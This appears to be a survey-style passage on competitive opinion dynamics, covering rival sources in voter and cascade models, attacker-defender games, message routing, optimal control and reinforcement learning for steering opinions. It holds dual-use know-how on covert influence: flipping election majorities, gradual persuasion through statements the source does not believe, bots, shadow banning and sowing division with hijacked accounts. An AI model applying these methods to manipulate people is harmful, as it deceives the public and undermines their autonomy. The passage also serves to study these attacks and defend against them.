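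Research on rival sources began with cascade models. *Competitive Influence Maximization in Social Networks* (Bharathi, Kempe and Salek, 2007) models companies that each seed a competing product. In the model, each person adopts the first product to reach them and keeps it.

Suppose seven people stand in a line, a message takes a day to cross each link, and a rival has seeded the third person. A source with one seed should choose the fourth person, winning four people and leaving the rival three. If the rival had seeded the fourth person instead, the source could win at most three. Without a rival, any seed would reach all seven.

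When a source chooses seeds in reply to a rival's, each added seed brings diminishing returns, for much the same reason as with reach. Once the time each link takes to cross is fixed, each person goes to the source whose seed can reach them first. Everyone on the quickest path from that seed goes to the same source, so the rival cannot block the message on the way. A set of seeds therefore wins everyone whom at least one of its members would win alone, and the greedy algorithm keeps its 63% guarantee. This requires that the source know the rival's seeds and that those seeds stay fixed. In many other models of competing cascades, even a rough approximation is NP-hard.

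The first-arrival rule suits products better than opinions. Someone who has just signed a two-year phone contract will not switch because a friend recommends another provider the next day. But people who have heard the case for closing the high street may still change their minds, or stay undecided, after hearing the case against it. *Strategic Resource Allocation for Competitive Influence in Social Networks* (2014) uses the voter model for two rival marketing campaigns, partly because the model lets people change their preferences.

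### Two sources and one person

In the voter model, everyone holds opinion 0 or 1. From time to time, each person copies the opinion of one contact, chosen at random according to the influence weights. An outside source is an extra contact that never changes its opinion.

Let a_i be the weight person i gives to a source promoting opinion 1, and b_i the weight they give to a rival promoting 0. (The letter a stood for stubbornness in earlier formulas.) Write p_i for the probability that i holds opinion 1 and d_i for the sum of i's link weights. The probabilities settle when i is as likely to switch from 0 to 1 as from 1 to 0:

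(1 − p_i)(a_i + Σ_j w_ij p_j) = p_i (b_i + Σ_j w_ij (1 − p_j)).

Multiplying out and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives the equation that Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent (2026), in *Speaking of Opinions*, use in their review of opinion manipulation:

(a_i + b_i + d_i) p_i = a_i + Σ_j w_ij p_j.

A person with no contacts except the two sources therefore settles at

p = a / (a + b).

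Someone who gives the source twice as much weight as the rival holds the source's opinion two-thirds of the time. If opinions are instead numbers that people average, the same equation applies, and this person's opinion settles at 2/3.

An inner opinion s with a weight of 1 has the same effect as two opposed sources, one at opinion 1 with weight s and one at opinion 0 with weight 1 − s. Two campaigns, with weight a for opinion 1 and weight b for opinion 0, bring a person without contacts to (s + a)/(1 + a + b). If each campaign has a weight of 1, someone with an inner opinion of 0.2 moves to 0.4, and someone at 0.8 moves to 0.6. Evenly matched campaigns that reach everyone equally therefore draw people towards the middle, and they push people apart only when they concentrate on different people.

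### Where to spend against a known rival

Suppose the rival has spent 1 on one person and 4 on another, and the two have no contact with each other. Each unit of spending buys one unit of weight. If the source spends a₁ and a₂, the average opinion is

½ × [a₁/(a₁ + 1) + a₂/(a₂ + 4)].

Initially, spending on the first person raises that person's opinion four times as fast as spending on the second raises theirs, because there is less opposition to overcome. The advantage shrinks as spending on the first person grows. Once the source has spent 1 on the first person, spending a little more on either person raises their opinion by the same amount.

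| Source's budget | Best division | Average opinion | Copying the rival's proportions | All on the first person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 4 and 6 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.455 |

When the source divides its spending in the best way, the total weight a + b on each person it spends on is proportional to the square root of what the rival has spent on that person. A poor source should therefore avoid the rival's main target, while a rich one should spend most there. In this example, the best strategy switches from the first to the second just as the average passes 0.5.

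In *Zealotry and Influence Maximization in the Voter Model*, Romero Moreno, Manino and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern when the opposition comes from people's own bias. A source should spend more on the biased people ("zealots" in the paper) when its budget is large or the bias is mild, and more on everyone else when its budget is small or the bias is strong.

Detailed knowledge of the network also seems to matter most to the weaker side. *When not to target negative ties?* (2025) simulates networks in which some links are negative, meaning that a person adopts the opposite of a contact's opinion, and measures how much a source gains by knowing which links these are. The gain in vote share was at most 1% for a source with more money than its rival, but reached 17.85% for a source with three-tenths of the rival's budget, though this depended on the rival's strategy. The simulations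 assume that people react against those they distrust, but the evidence for this is weak.

### Shadowing and shielding

If a link of weight 1 joins the two people in the example, spending 2 on each gives an average of 0.481 instead of 0.5. As the link gets stronger, their opinions converge and the average approaches 4/(4 + 5), or 0.444, which depends only on each side's total spending. Links therefore reduce the advantage of spending where the rival is weak. They also let the source limit the rival's influence by spending on the contacts of the rival's targets.

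Three people, D, E and F, are linked in a line, and both links have weight 1. The rival has spent 1 on D, and the source has 1 to spend.

| Source's spending | D | E | F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on D | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| All on E | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| All on F | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 0.39 on D, 0.38 on E, 0.23 on F | 0.429 | 0.636 | 0.704 | 0.590 |

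If the source can choose only one person, it should choose E, who stands between the rival's target and F. If it can divide its money, it should spend nearly as much on D as on E.

*Shadowing and shielding* (Romero Moreno, Chakraborty and Brede, 2021) defines shadowing as spending on the rival's own targets, and shielding as spending on those targets' direct contacts. It compares sources that choose a fixed number of people with sources that can divide their money freely, both against a rival that does not respond. When the source has to pick a fixed number, choosing well-connected people accounts for much of the best strategy. It explains far less when the money is divisible, and shadowing and shielding then describe the best plans very well.

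Estrada and colleagues explain how the two strategies arise when people give much more weight to their contacts than to either source. In a first approximation, the source should shadow, regardless of how many contacts the rival's targets have. Shadowing helps most when the rival's spending is very uneven. Shielding appears in a more precise approximation. People with many contacts are more likely to know one of the rival's targets, so some of the apparent preference for hubs may be shielding.

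The best targets also depend on the deadline. *Effects of Time Horizons on Influence Maximization in the Voter Dynamics* (2018) recommends targeting people with few contacts when time is short and hubs, who have many, when time is plentiful. Hubs take longer to win over because they have so many others to copy that they rarely copy the source. If everyone already agrees with the source and the deadline is near, the source should target exactly the same people as its rival, to delay the spread of the rival's influence.

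### When moving second helps

In the example with two unconnected people, a source with a budget of 4 reaches 0.5 only because the rival spent unevenly. If the rival had spent 2.5 on each person, the source could have reached at most 0.444. Moving second helps when the first mover has spent unevenly and the second mover can see it.

Romero Moreno and colleagues showed that when both sources can keep adjusting, the only pure Nash equilibrium is for each to divide its budget equally among everyone. We can check that this is an equilibrium when links run equally both ways. If both sources divide their budgets evenly, everyone has the same opinion and the same influence, so neither source gains by shifting some of its budget from one person to another. The average opinion still favours the source with the larger budget, but neither source gains from seeing the other's plan first.

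When sources choose people instead of dividing money, the advantage can go to the one that moves first. In the line of seven, a rival that moves first can take the middle person, and the source that moves second is bound to lose. *Competitive Influence Maximisation using Voting Dynamics* considers a star, where one central person has links to everyone else. If the source knows the rival's plan, it can calculate a best reply, and if not, the paper looks for an equilibrium.

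A source may also choose when to start. Estrada and colleagues describe a model by Cai and colleagues in which each side spreads its budget evenly from its starting date until a vote. A later start lets a side spend more per day but leaves less time for opinions to pass between people. The side with more money should start earlier.

### Two camps of leaders

Some sources cannot divide their effort finely because they need to recruit people as full-time advocates. Yi, Castiglia and Patterson (2019), in *Shifting Opinions in a Social Network Through Leader Selection*, studied two parties that each control a set of leaders. One party's leaders always express 0, and the other's always express 1. Everyone else has no inner opinion and averages their contacts' opinions. A person's settled opinion is the probability that a random walk starting from them reaches a leader at 1 before a leader at 0.

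With the rival's leaders fixed, a party chooses at most k of its own to maximise the average opinion. Yi and colleagues proved that finding the best set is NP-hard. The average opinion has diminishing returns as the party adds leaders, so the greedy algorithm guarantees at least 63% of the highest possible average.

They also considered parties that want a particular average opinion, such as 0.5 to balance a divided population. The ordinary greedy algorithm may overshoot this target, so their version skips any leader who would push the average above a ceiling. It tries different ceilings, narrowing the range each time, and keeps the set of leaders that came closest to the target.

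The guarantee for this version is weak. At best, it ensures that the average will lie between about 63% and 158% of what the ideal set would achieve, and it guarantees nothing if a single leader is enough to reach the target. In practice, the method did much better. On a network of 13,086 Twitter accounts linked by retweets, with 100 leaders on each side, it came within 0.001 of targets of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

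On the same network, one well-chosen leader raised the average to 0.9996 against a single rival leader chosen at random. When the leader was chosen at random instead, four trials gave averages between 0.002 and 0.577. These extremes arise because only the leaders have fixed opinions. Yi and colleagues also analysed leaders who listen to their contacts as well as to their party, but the two parties are still the only lasting influences.

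### Campaigns in several phases

Opinions from one campaign may carry over to the next. *Optimal Multiphase Investment Strategies for Influencing Opinions in a Social Network* (Dhamal, Ben-Ameur and colleagues, 2018) models this by treating the opinion a person reaches in one phase as their inner opinion in the next. In the model, two camps each decide whom to spend on and when.

Suppose a columnist listens to no one else and keeps 0.9 of their previous opinion from one phase to the next. Each of the columnist's 30 readers gives a weight of 0.6 to their own previous opinion and 0.3 to the columnist's current one. If a camp raises the columnist's opinion by 0.1 in the second and last phase, each reader's opinion rises by 0.03, and the total rise, including the columnist's, is 1.0. If the camp spends in the first phase instead, 0.09 of the columnist's increase remains in the second. Each reader's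 opinion is then up by 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.045, and the total is 1.44, so the camp should spend early. If everyone kept only 0.4 of their previous opinion, spending early would produce a total of 0.76, less than the 1.0 from spending late, so the camp should wait.

In the basic version, each unit a camp spends on a given person in a given phase adds a fixed amount to the final total, whatever the other camp does. Each camp can therefore ignore its rival and does best by spending its whole budget on the single best person in the better phase. If there is a limit on spending per person, the camp works down a ranked list of people and phases until its money runs out. A camp that plans only for the first phase may choose the wrong person.

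This independence comes from the assumption that spending is additive. Under the a/(a + b) law, the rival's spending changes the effect of each extra unit, so each camp has to take the other's spending into account. The additive version also lets opinions grow without limit unless spending is capped, so its conclusion that a camp should spend everything on one person is doubtful.

In Dhamal and colleagues' second, more realistic version, a person who already leans towards a camp gives that camp's spending more weight and the rival's less. Early spending therefore makes later spending more effective, and each camp's plan depends on the other's. Each camp still needs to choose only one person per phase, but it may now have reason to divide its budget between the phases. *A Two Phase Investment Game for Competitive Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2018) gives a formula for the best division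 for a camp without a rival, given the two people it pays. The camp can find its best plan in polynomial time by applying the formula to every possible pair. For two camps, Dhamal and colleagues proved that equilibria exist under certain assumptions and that an algorithm can find them in polynomial time.

### The Social Influence Game

Many contests have more than two sides, as when a foreign state interferes in a two-party election. *Multiagent Social Influence* (Tumu, Vasile and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Social Influence Game, which allows any number of sources. Each source has a target opinion and a fixed budget of influence weight, which it divides among people in the network. Each person repeatedly averages their contacts' opinions and the sources' targets, with each target weighted by the influence its source assigns to that person. Because the sources never stop, starting opinions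 eventually have no effect. The a/(a + b) law extends directly to someone without contacts, who settles at the average of all the targets under the same weights.

To treat the sources equally, Tumu and colleagues placed each pair of targets the same distance apart. Two targets form the ends of a line, three form the corners of a triangle, and four form the corners of a tetrahedron, so opinions need more than one dimension when there are more than two sources.

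Finding a source's best reply is a non-convex problem, because the source's spending also reduces the share of attention that people give to everyone else. Tumu and colleagues' method treats that effect as fixed, solves the resulting simpler problem, moves the source's plan a little towards the solution and repeats. Its results were on average within 7% of those from a slower general-purpose method. It handled networks of 1,000 people, while the slower method found no solution within 2,000 seconds for networks of more than 100.

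Across 100 random networks of 100 people, the best plans spent most of the budget on the most central tenth. Dividing the money in proportion to centrality scored 0.423 on the source's objective, compared with 0.500 for the optimised plans. In smaller examples with three sources, the results depended on the shape of the network:

| Network | Where the optimised source spent its budget |
|---|---|
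| Three people, one of them central | All on the central person |
| Star | All on the central person |
| Groups of five and three, joined by one intermediary | Most on the larger group, the rest on the intermediary's contact in the smaller group |

In the last network the source spent nothing on the intermediary, although that person was the only connection between the groups.

This concentration on central people differs from the equilibrium in which rivals spend equally on everyone because the links are different. In Tumu and colleagues' networks, each person divides the same total weight among their contacts, so people with many listeners have more influence. If its rivals spend equally on everyone, a source's best reply is therefore no longer to do the same.

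Careful planning helped most when budgets were small but large enough to have some effect. The gain over unplanned spending rose until each source had a budget of 0.1, then fell, with a sharp drop above 1. The other sources spent at random, and when all the sources had large budgets, this spending overwhelmed the effect of one good plan. The paper contradicts itself on whether large networks are easier or harder to shift.

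Only one source optimises in these experiments, so they show the best reply to opponents that don't plan, rather than an equilibrium. Real parties and companies do plan, and would move money towards the network's central people once they saw a rival winning them over.

### An attacker and a defender

*The Effect of Network Topology on the Equilibria of Influence-Opinion Games* (Bayiz, Amini and colleagues, 2025) models a contest in which both sides plan. An attacker wants to move people towards a target, and a defender wants to keep their opinions where they are. In each round the attacker chooses a message, then the defender sees it and chooses a reply. This is a Stackelberg game, in which the first player plans for the second player's best response.

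The model combines a fast process with a slow one. Within a round, both messages pass between people, who are more likely to see and share opinions close to their own. If someone receives equal amounts of both messages, the two cancel out. At the end of the round, people shift their opinions mainly towards whichever message had more effect on them, but are also drawn back towards their original views. Their new opinions then determine whom they listen to in the next round.

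Bayiz and colleagues ran the game on 3,000 simulated people and on a Facebook network of 4,038. In both, the attacker concentrated on groups near its target and won over part of the population, while the defender held the rest. In the simulated network, opinions had two dimensions and the attacker cared about only one. It used the other to move its message closer to a dense group, won that group's attention, and then drew some of its members towards the target. The defender had the advantage of moving second in each round, but its penalty for extreme messages was four times the attacker's.

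The attacker did best when like-minded people clustered to a moderate degree. When people listened only to others with very similar opinions, the attacker's message could not travel far. With less clustering, the simulated population could split into two camps. With somewhat less than that, the attacker won over most people, and with less still, people returned to their original opinions. When everyone listened to everyone equally, the two sides' messages cancelled out wherever they started.

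A platform that tries to protect its users by showing them more varied opinions could therefore make an attack easier, if its users start out strongly clustered and it stops halfway. The evidence for this is thin. Bayiz and colleagues could only approximate the equilibria, and they assumed that each side thinks it plans slightly more deeply than its opponent. The Facebook results fluctuated, and the users' opinions came from an algorithm for drawing networks rather than from the users themselves.

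### What a defender can do

The simplest defence is to answer the attacker, but this can take more weight than the attacker has. Suppose someone without contacts has an inner opinion of 0.2, and an attacker with a weight of 1 raises their expressed opinion to 0.6. An opposing source needs a weight of 4 to bring it back to 0.2. For someone with an inner opinion of 0.5 it needs 1, and for someone at 0.8 only 0.25. In general, for an inner opinion s, it needs (1 − s)/s times the attacker's weight, so fully protecting someone takes more weight the further their inner opinion is from the attacker's view.

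A defender can also stop the attacker's message from spreading. In a first-arrival cascade, one way is to seed a true message next to the false one. In the line of seven, for instance, seeding the fourth person keeps the rival's message from the three people beyond. A platform can restrict the spread directly. *Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning* simulates a platform that secretly shows people fewer of certain users' posts and updates its choices every day for a year. Blocking an average of at most 5% of the influence across links improved the platform's result by 7% to 60%, depending on the network and the goal. The goals included moving the average opinion and making opinions either more alike or more divided, so a platform could use the same tool to protect people or to steer them. The simulation assumes bounded confidence, for which the evidence is mixed.

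A defender with limited means needs to know whom to protect. *Countering Election Sway* studies this problem from the attacker's side and gives three algorithms for pushing the median opinion past 0.5. The attacker cannot change anyone's inner opinion, but can make people completely stubborn or completely open to influence. The first algorithm replaces the median with a smoother measure, partway between the median and the mean, and adjusts everyone's stubbornness in small steps to raise it. The second gives each person a score that rises steeply as their opinion passes 0.5, and maximises the total. The third is a greedy search that saves time by reusing earlier estimates of each person's effect.

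The paper tests these algorithms on networks of people posting about topics such as gun control, vaccines and the war in Ukraine. Changing a small percentage of the people was often enough to flip the majority, and the first algorithm usually needed the smallest budget. Many of these networks were closely divided. In one, the median opinion was 0.85 but the average was 0.51. The tests set everyone's stubbornness to 0.5 at the start, estimated inner opinions from the posts and gave the attacker full knowledge of both values.

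Knowing which people could tip the majority may help a defender decide where to send counter-messages or look for manipulation. But the paper tests only attacks. And the algorithm that usually did best spreads small changes over many people, so it may not produce a short list of people to protect.

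## Sources that keep acting: message routing, learning and control

Most of the sources described so far make one decision, such as whom to recruit or how to divide a budget, and then let opinions settle. *Analysis and Control of Beliefs in Social Networks* (Wang, Krim and Viniotis, 2014), for example, describes a doctor who chooses a few patients to keep telling others that a treatment will help. If patients are neutral on average, and the chance that two of them are in contact depends only on how many contacts each has, the doctor should choose those with the most contacts.

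A source that follows opinions as they change can send its next message to someone who has become easier to persuade, or adjust what it says as people come closer to its view. *Smart Information Spreading for Opinion Maximization in Social Networks* (Nayak, Hosseinalipour and Dai, 2019) studies a source that recommends a recipient each time someone passes on one of its messages, while its rivals' messages go to random contacts.

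### Opinions as counts of messages

In this model, each person keeps a count for every side of an issue. The counts rise as messages arrive and fade over time. If n messages from one side reach a person in a round, then

new count = β × old count + ζ × n.

Here β, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old count the person keeps, and ζ is the weight they give to a new message. Their opinion of a side is that side's share of their total count. Someone with counts of 1 and 1 has the same opinion, 0.5, as someone with counts of 10 and 10, but holds it less firmly. In this model a person's stubbornness builds up with every message they hear, whereas in the Friedkin-Johnsen model it is fixed.

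If a person's opinion of the source's side is μ and their counts add up to ρ, one message from the source raises that opinion by

gain = ζ(1 − μ) / (βρ + ζ).

With no fading and a weight of 1, this becomes (1 − μ)/(ρ + 1).

| Counts for source and rival | Opinion before | Opinion after one message | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.024 |
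| 1 and 5 | 0.167 | 0.286 | 0.119 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.500 | 0.571 | 0.071 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.024 |

Nayak and colleagues conclude that, if only the immediate gain matters, the best person to message is someone with a weakly held, neutral view. A weakly held view clearly helps, but the case for neutrality is less clear-cut. In the last three rows, which have the same total count, messaging the most opposed person produces the largest gain. Neutral people are the better targets in the researchers' example only because everyone starts with a count of 1 for each side, and the rival messages that make people opposed also make their opinions firmer.

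Neutral people are also better targets because they help spread the message. In each round, a person either sends a personal message, which affects nobody's opinion, or picks a message at random from the last 20 they received. They forward it with a probability equal to their opinion of the side it came from. After hearing from the source, the person with counts of 1 and 1 would forward its message two times in three, and the person with counts of 1 and 5 less than one time in three.

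Fading multiplies all of a person's counts by the same factor β, so it leaves their opinion unchanged but lets new messages change it more. If a source and its rival send someone a steady a and b messages per round, that person's opinion settles at a/(a + b), as it does with two sources in the voter model. The source therefore has to keep sending messages to maintain its influence. Suppose each side sends one message per round and β is 0.9, so the counts settle at 10 and 10. If the source stops and the rival continues, the person's opinion falls from 0.5 to 0.26 in ten rounds.

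### Spreading the effort

Suppose two people each have counts of 1 and 1, and the source has two messages to send. Sending one to each person raises total opinion by 0.333. Sending both to the same person raises it by 0.25, because the second message adds only 0.083.

The source's messages are in different people's hands, which makes it hard to avoid this waste. If two members of the network each hold a message and both send it to whoever is easiest to move, they will often pick the same person. If they toss coins instead, they pick different people half the time, and the expected gain is 0.292. Nayak and colleagues therefore choose recipients at random, but favour those with larger gains. The chance of picking a contact is proportional to

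e^(gain/T),

where a higher T makes the choice more random. With the value they used for 1,000 people, T = 0.015, a contact with a gain of 0.167 is 24 times as likely to get the message as one with a gain of 0.119. With T = 0.03, the value for 10,000 people, the first contact is only five times as likely to get it.

### Looking ahead

The simplest of their four algorithms is local and short-sighted. It considers only the contacts of the person who holds the message, and only the immediate gain from each. This can go wrong when someone who is easy to persuade has stubborn friends. A forward-looking version adds what could happen next:

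value of sending to x = gain from x + γ × (highest value among x's other contacts).

The discount γ makes later gains count for less. Suppose one contact offers a gain of 0.17 now and at most 0.02 at the next step, while another offers 0.05 now and 0.17 next. With γ = 0.95, their values are 0.19 and 0.21, so the second contact is better. The algorithm repeats this calculation four or five times to look further ahead. It also lowers γ by 3% each round because predictions become less reliable as more messages circulate and beliefs change faster.

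Nayak and colleagues describe this as Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions work best in the long run, typically by trial and error. Their algorithm instead calculates every gain from known beliefs, so it is closer to planning than to learning.

The other two algorithms use a central controller, which draws up 20 sets of recommendations covering everyone about to forward one of the source's messages. It simulates each set four or five steps ahead and uses the best. One version draws up the sets from immediate gains, and the other from the Q-learning values. Both require information on everyone's opinion of every side, the whole network and the position of every source, whereas the local algorithms require information only on a person's own contacts.

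The researchers tested the algorithms on artificial networks of 1,000 and 10,000 people and on a Facebook network of 4,039. One strategic source competed with two random ones for 100 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results of 100 runs. On the smallest network, the forward-looking central algorithm did best and the short-sighted local one did worst, but all four clearly beat random forwarding. The central algorithms were too slow for the larger networks. The forward-looking local algorithm ended with an average opinion about 25% higher than the short-sighted local one. The gap was wider on the Facebook network than on the artificial ones, because looking ahead helped messages leave the source's close-knit community.

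Routing could also make up for a poor position. A strategic source far from the network's hubs outperformed better-placed random rivals, including one at a hub. Position still mattered, since final opinion correlated at 0.77 with a measure of the source's centrality that accounts for all routes through the network.

These results show the advantage of routing messages when nobody else does. Rivals who plan, as in many of the contests described earlier, might target the same weakly held opinions. The source also has to know how firmly people hold their views and how quickly they forget. Nayak and colleagues suggest estimating these from ratings and past messages, but do not attempt it. Their simulated users may decline to forward a message, but those who forward it always follow the advice about whom to send it to. Real people usually decide that for themselves, although a platform could influence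 them by suggesting contacts when they share something.

### Paying for every push

Optimal control, which engineers use for problems such as guiding an aircraft on as little fuel as possible, allows a source to push any person by any amount at any time. The source tries to minimise a cost that combines people's distance from its target with its own effort. Estrada and colleagues give a standard version:

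cost = ∫ [½ Σ_i (z_i − z*)² + (ν/2) Σ_i u_i²] dt.

Here z* is the target, u_i is the push on person i, and ν sets the size of the penalty for pushing. The integral runs from the start of the campaign to its end.

For one person without contacts and a campaign with no deadline, we can solve the problem by hand. Suppose the source always pushes with strength k times the remaining gap. The gap then shrinks as e^(−kt), and the total cost is the square of the initial gap times (1/k + νk)/4. This is lowest when k = 1/√ν. The source should therefore push hardest at the start and ease off as the person approaches the target. If the penalty ν on pushing quadruples, the source should move the person half as fast.

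A source that can push each person in a population individually can bring them all to any target opinion, though extreme targets take much longer. This follows from the assumption that everyone gives way to a push.

Sources more often work through other people. Albi, Pareschi and Zanella (2014), in *Boltzmann type control of opinion consensus through leaders*, modelled leaders who pull followers towards a target but also want to stay close to them. At any moment, the leaders head for

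ψ × target + (1 − ψ) × followers' average opinion.

Leaders with a high ψ are "radical", and those with a low ψ are "populistic". If the target is 1, the followers average 0.2 and ψ is 0.25, the leaders head for 0.4. Once the followers reach 0.4, the leaders head for 0.55. If followers listen to all leaders equally, however extreme the leaders' views, they eventually reach the target for any ψ above zero, and a lower ψ only delays them.

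Leaders can also use incentives. *Containment Control Approach for Steering Opinion in a Social Network* (2025) uses the Friedkin-Johnsen model, with stubborn leaders who attach rewards to different opinions. Other people see only the rewards of those who influence them, and adjust their starting opinions and influence weights to earn more.

### People who ignore distant views

A source benefits from staying close to its followers' opinions when people ignore opinions too far from their own. In Krause's 1997 bounded confidence model, each person moves to the mean of their own opinion and all others within a distance ε of it.

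A source wants to move a person's opinion from 0.2 to 0.8, but the person ignores any statement more than ε = 0.15 away from their current opinion. Saying 0.8 immediately would therefore have no effect. The highest value the source can usefully state is 0.35, which moves the person to 0.275. It can then say 0.425, which moves them to 0.35, and so on. Each statement moves the person by 0.075, so the source needs eight. If ten people start together at 0.2, each averages the source's statement with ten existing opinions, and the source needs 44 statements.

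Planning such a campaign is hard even for a small group. *Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with 11 voters, whose opinions start at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, all with ε = 0.15. Parties stand at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and each voter chooses the nearest. A source campaigning for the middle party can state one opinion per period and wants as many voters as possible between 0.375 and 0.625 on election day.

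| Periods before the vote | Most voters the source can win |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 to 6 | 6 |
| 7 to 9 | at least 8 |
| 10 | 11 |

The paper's summary table gives five voters for four periods, but its text describes a plan that wins six. The researchers had expected to solve this example quickly, but they could not establish the best results for seven to nine periods. In the plans they proved to be the best, the early statements were always at the edge of some voter's range, where they pulled that voter as far as possible. The researchers found no other obvious pattern.

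More time did not always help. In one of five randomly generated examples, the source could win five voters with two periods but only three with three periods, because the voters' influence on one another interfered. Tiny errors could also ruin a plan. One plan appeared to win ten voters but won only four when the researchers recalculated it with exact fractions instead of the computer's rounded numbers. A real source could never measure opinions that precisely. When the same voters averaged everyone's opinions with equal weights, they all ended up in the target range at once, whatever the source said.

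### Saying what people are ready to hear

Gradual persuasion may require a source to express opinions it does not hold. Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that their source says whatever works, whether or not it is true. They suggest a possible moral limit on how far its statements may be from its real view. Such a limit would protect some people. If a source at 0.8 may not say anything below 0.5, it cannot directly influence the person at 0.2. They also defend publishing such research, arguing that professional disinformation agencies already have this expertise and the public needs to understand it too.

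A source might also tell different people different things. Estrada and colleagues describe a model by Glendinning and others in which one member of a population lies in this way, with a penalty that grows with the distance between each lie and the liar's real opinion. When the penalty was small enough, the liar brought everyone to the target. When there were two liars with different targets, the weaker one did better than it would have alone, because the stronger one moved people into the weaker one's range.

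In this model, new links cannot bring people together across a gap in opinions wider than their confidence range, because people on either side of the gap ignore each other. When agreement is possible, the most efficient plan sometimes involves cutting links as well as adding them, so that people do not overshoot the target.

A source that can push people's opinions directly does not need them to listen. *Kinetic description of optimal control problems and applications to opinion consensus* (2014) simulates 200 people with bounded confidence, meaning that they respond only to opinions close to their own. With a high penalty on pushing, three separate groups remained, but with a penalty a thousandth as large, everyone gathered near the target. Advertising is a doubtful example of such a push, though, because people can ignore an advert as easily as they can ignore a friend.

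The right strategy therefore depends on how people respond to distant views. If the person at 0.2 gives equal weight to their own opinion and the source's, a statement of 1 moves them to 0.6 at once. If they have bounded confidence, the statement has no effect. The evidence for bounded confidence is mixed, so a source cannot be sure which applies. The cautious approach works in both cases, but more slowly than necessary if people listen to distant views.

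In *Optimal control in opinion dynamics models*, Kozitsin (2022) warns that a strategy derived from one model may fail in practice, and that researchers rarely test these models on real data. Kozitsin instead proposes recording how often people with one opinion switch to another after contact with someone who holds a given opinion. A table of these probabilities can represent averaging, bounded confidence or a reaction against others, and researchers can estimate it by following real people over time. The source then uses the table to plan what a fixed number of stubborn accounts, such as bots, should say at each moment. The calculation assumes a very large population in which anyone can meet anyone.

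### Learning while steering

A source can use reinforcement learning to steer opinion without a complete model of how people respond. *Opinion shaping in social networks using reinforcement learning* (2019) gives three algorithms for a planner choosing whom to convince without knowing the influence weights. *Towards Opinion Shaping* (2024) applies deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to bots that interact with users. Trial and error is much easier in a simulation, because researchers can restart a simulated population after a failed attempt, whereas each attempt in a real campaign changes the people involved.

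*On Online Control of Opinion Dynamics* (Paul, Cruz Juarez and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for trial and error by assuming that the source knows everything except each person's susceptibility to it. In each round, spending u_i on person i moves that person's opinion a fraction h_i u_i of the way to the target, where h_i is their susceptibility. Everyone then averages their opinion with their contacts' opinions.

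If the source knows the susceptibilities, it can spend more on people who are harder to move, so that everyone covers the same fraction of their remaining distance. With a budget C and enough rounds to spend it, this guarantees that

largest final gap ≤ largest initial gap × e^(−C/S), where S = Σ 1/h_i.

Suppose three people have susceptibilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, so S is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. A budget of 8 reduces the largest gap to at most 37% of its original size, and a budget of 16 reduces it to at most 14%. Half the budget goes to the least susceptible person. The model makes the source's task easier because people who have reached the target stay there without further spending. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, their inner opinions would pull them back.

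When the source does not know the susceptibilities, it predicts everyone's next opinion from its current estimates, compares the predictions with what happens and corrects the estimates. For example, if a person without contacts is 0.6 from the target and a push of 1 moves them by 0.18, their susceptibility is 0.3. The source learns less as opinions approach the target, because the same push moves this person by only 0.009 when they are 0.03 away, and a small measurement error could hide that change.

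The algorithm deals with this by alternating between learning and steering. It improves its estimates while everyone is some distance from the target, then moves people closer, and repeats this with smaller and smaller distances. Eventually it stops learning and only steers. Paul and colleagues proved that opinions still reach the target despite the remaining error in the estimates. Any push that is not too strong would eventually bring opinions to the target, but better estimates let the source get closer on a limited budget. In their simulations, a source that knew the susceptibilities from the start came closer to the target with the same budget.

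When susceptibilities were known, their method also ended closer to the target than a method from recommender-systems research, at every budget they tried. However, their method needs the full table of influence weights, while the recommender method can work without knowing how opinions spread. Their method also needs everyone's current opinion in every round, which they suggest getting from clicks, ratings, purchases or surveys.

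## Steering with incomplete knowledge, 2020 to 2026

Real sources are rarely sure what people think or who influences whom. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the source's goal. When everyone has equal influence, a source that changes inner opinions doesn't need to know the network, but it does benefit from knowing the opinions. Suppose opinions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the source can change 10% of them to 1. Choosing the most opposed people raises the average opinion by 0.095. Choosing at random, which requires no knowledge of opinions, raises it by 0.05, about half as much.

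A source that wants to divide people can often do well with the map alone.

### Attacks that aim at division

Some covert campaigns seem to want conflict more than victory for one side. Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks*, cite the US indictment of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which accused it of trying to "sow discord" in American politics. Researchers measure the result of such an attack by polarisation, the sum of squared distances from the average, or by disagreement, which counts only differences between contacts:

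disagreement = Σ w_ij (z_i − z_j)², summing over links.

In *Network disruption*, Chen and Rácz (2020) considered an attacker who takes over k accounts and changes their inner opinions. They proved that the attacker should always set each account's opinion to 0 or 1. Their smallest example has two people who both start at 0.5 and are joined by a link of weight 1.

| Inner opinions | Expressed opinions | Average | Disagreement |
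|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 1/6 and 1/3 | 0.25 | 1/36 |
| 0 and 1 | 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.5 | 4/36 |

The second change cancels the first one's effect on the average but adds three times as much disagreement as the first did. Efforts to increase disagreement can therefore have increasing returns, so the greedy algorithm's usual guarantee no longer holds.

In this model, k accounts in a network of n people can move the average opinion by at most k/n and raise polarisation by at most 3k in total, or 3k/n per person. Both limits are proportional to the number of accounts. Division is easier to produce mainly because a group that largely agrees starts with so little of it. The attacker also doesn't have to move everyone the same way, since opposite pushes cancel in the average but not in the squared distances.

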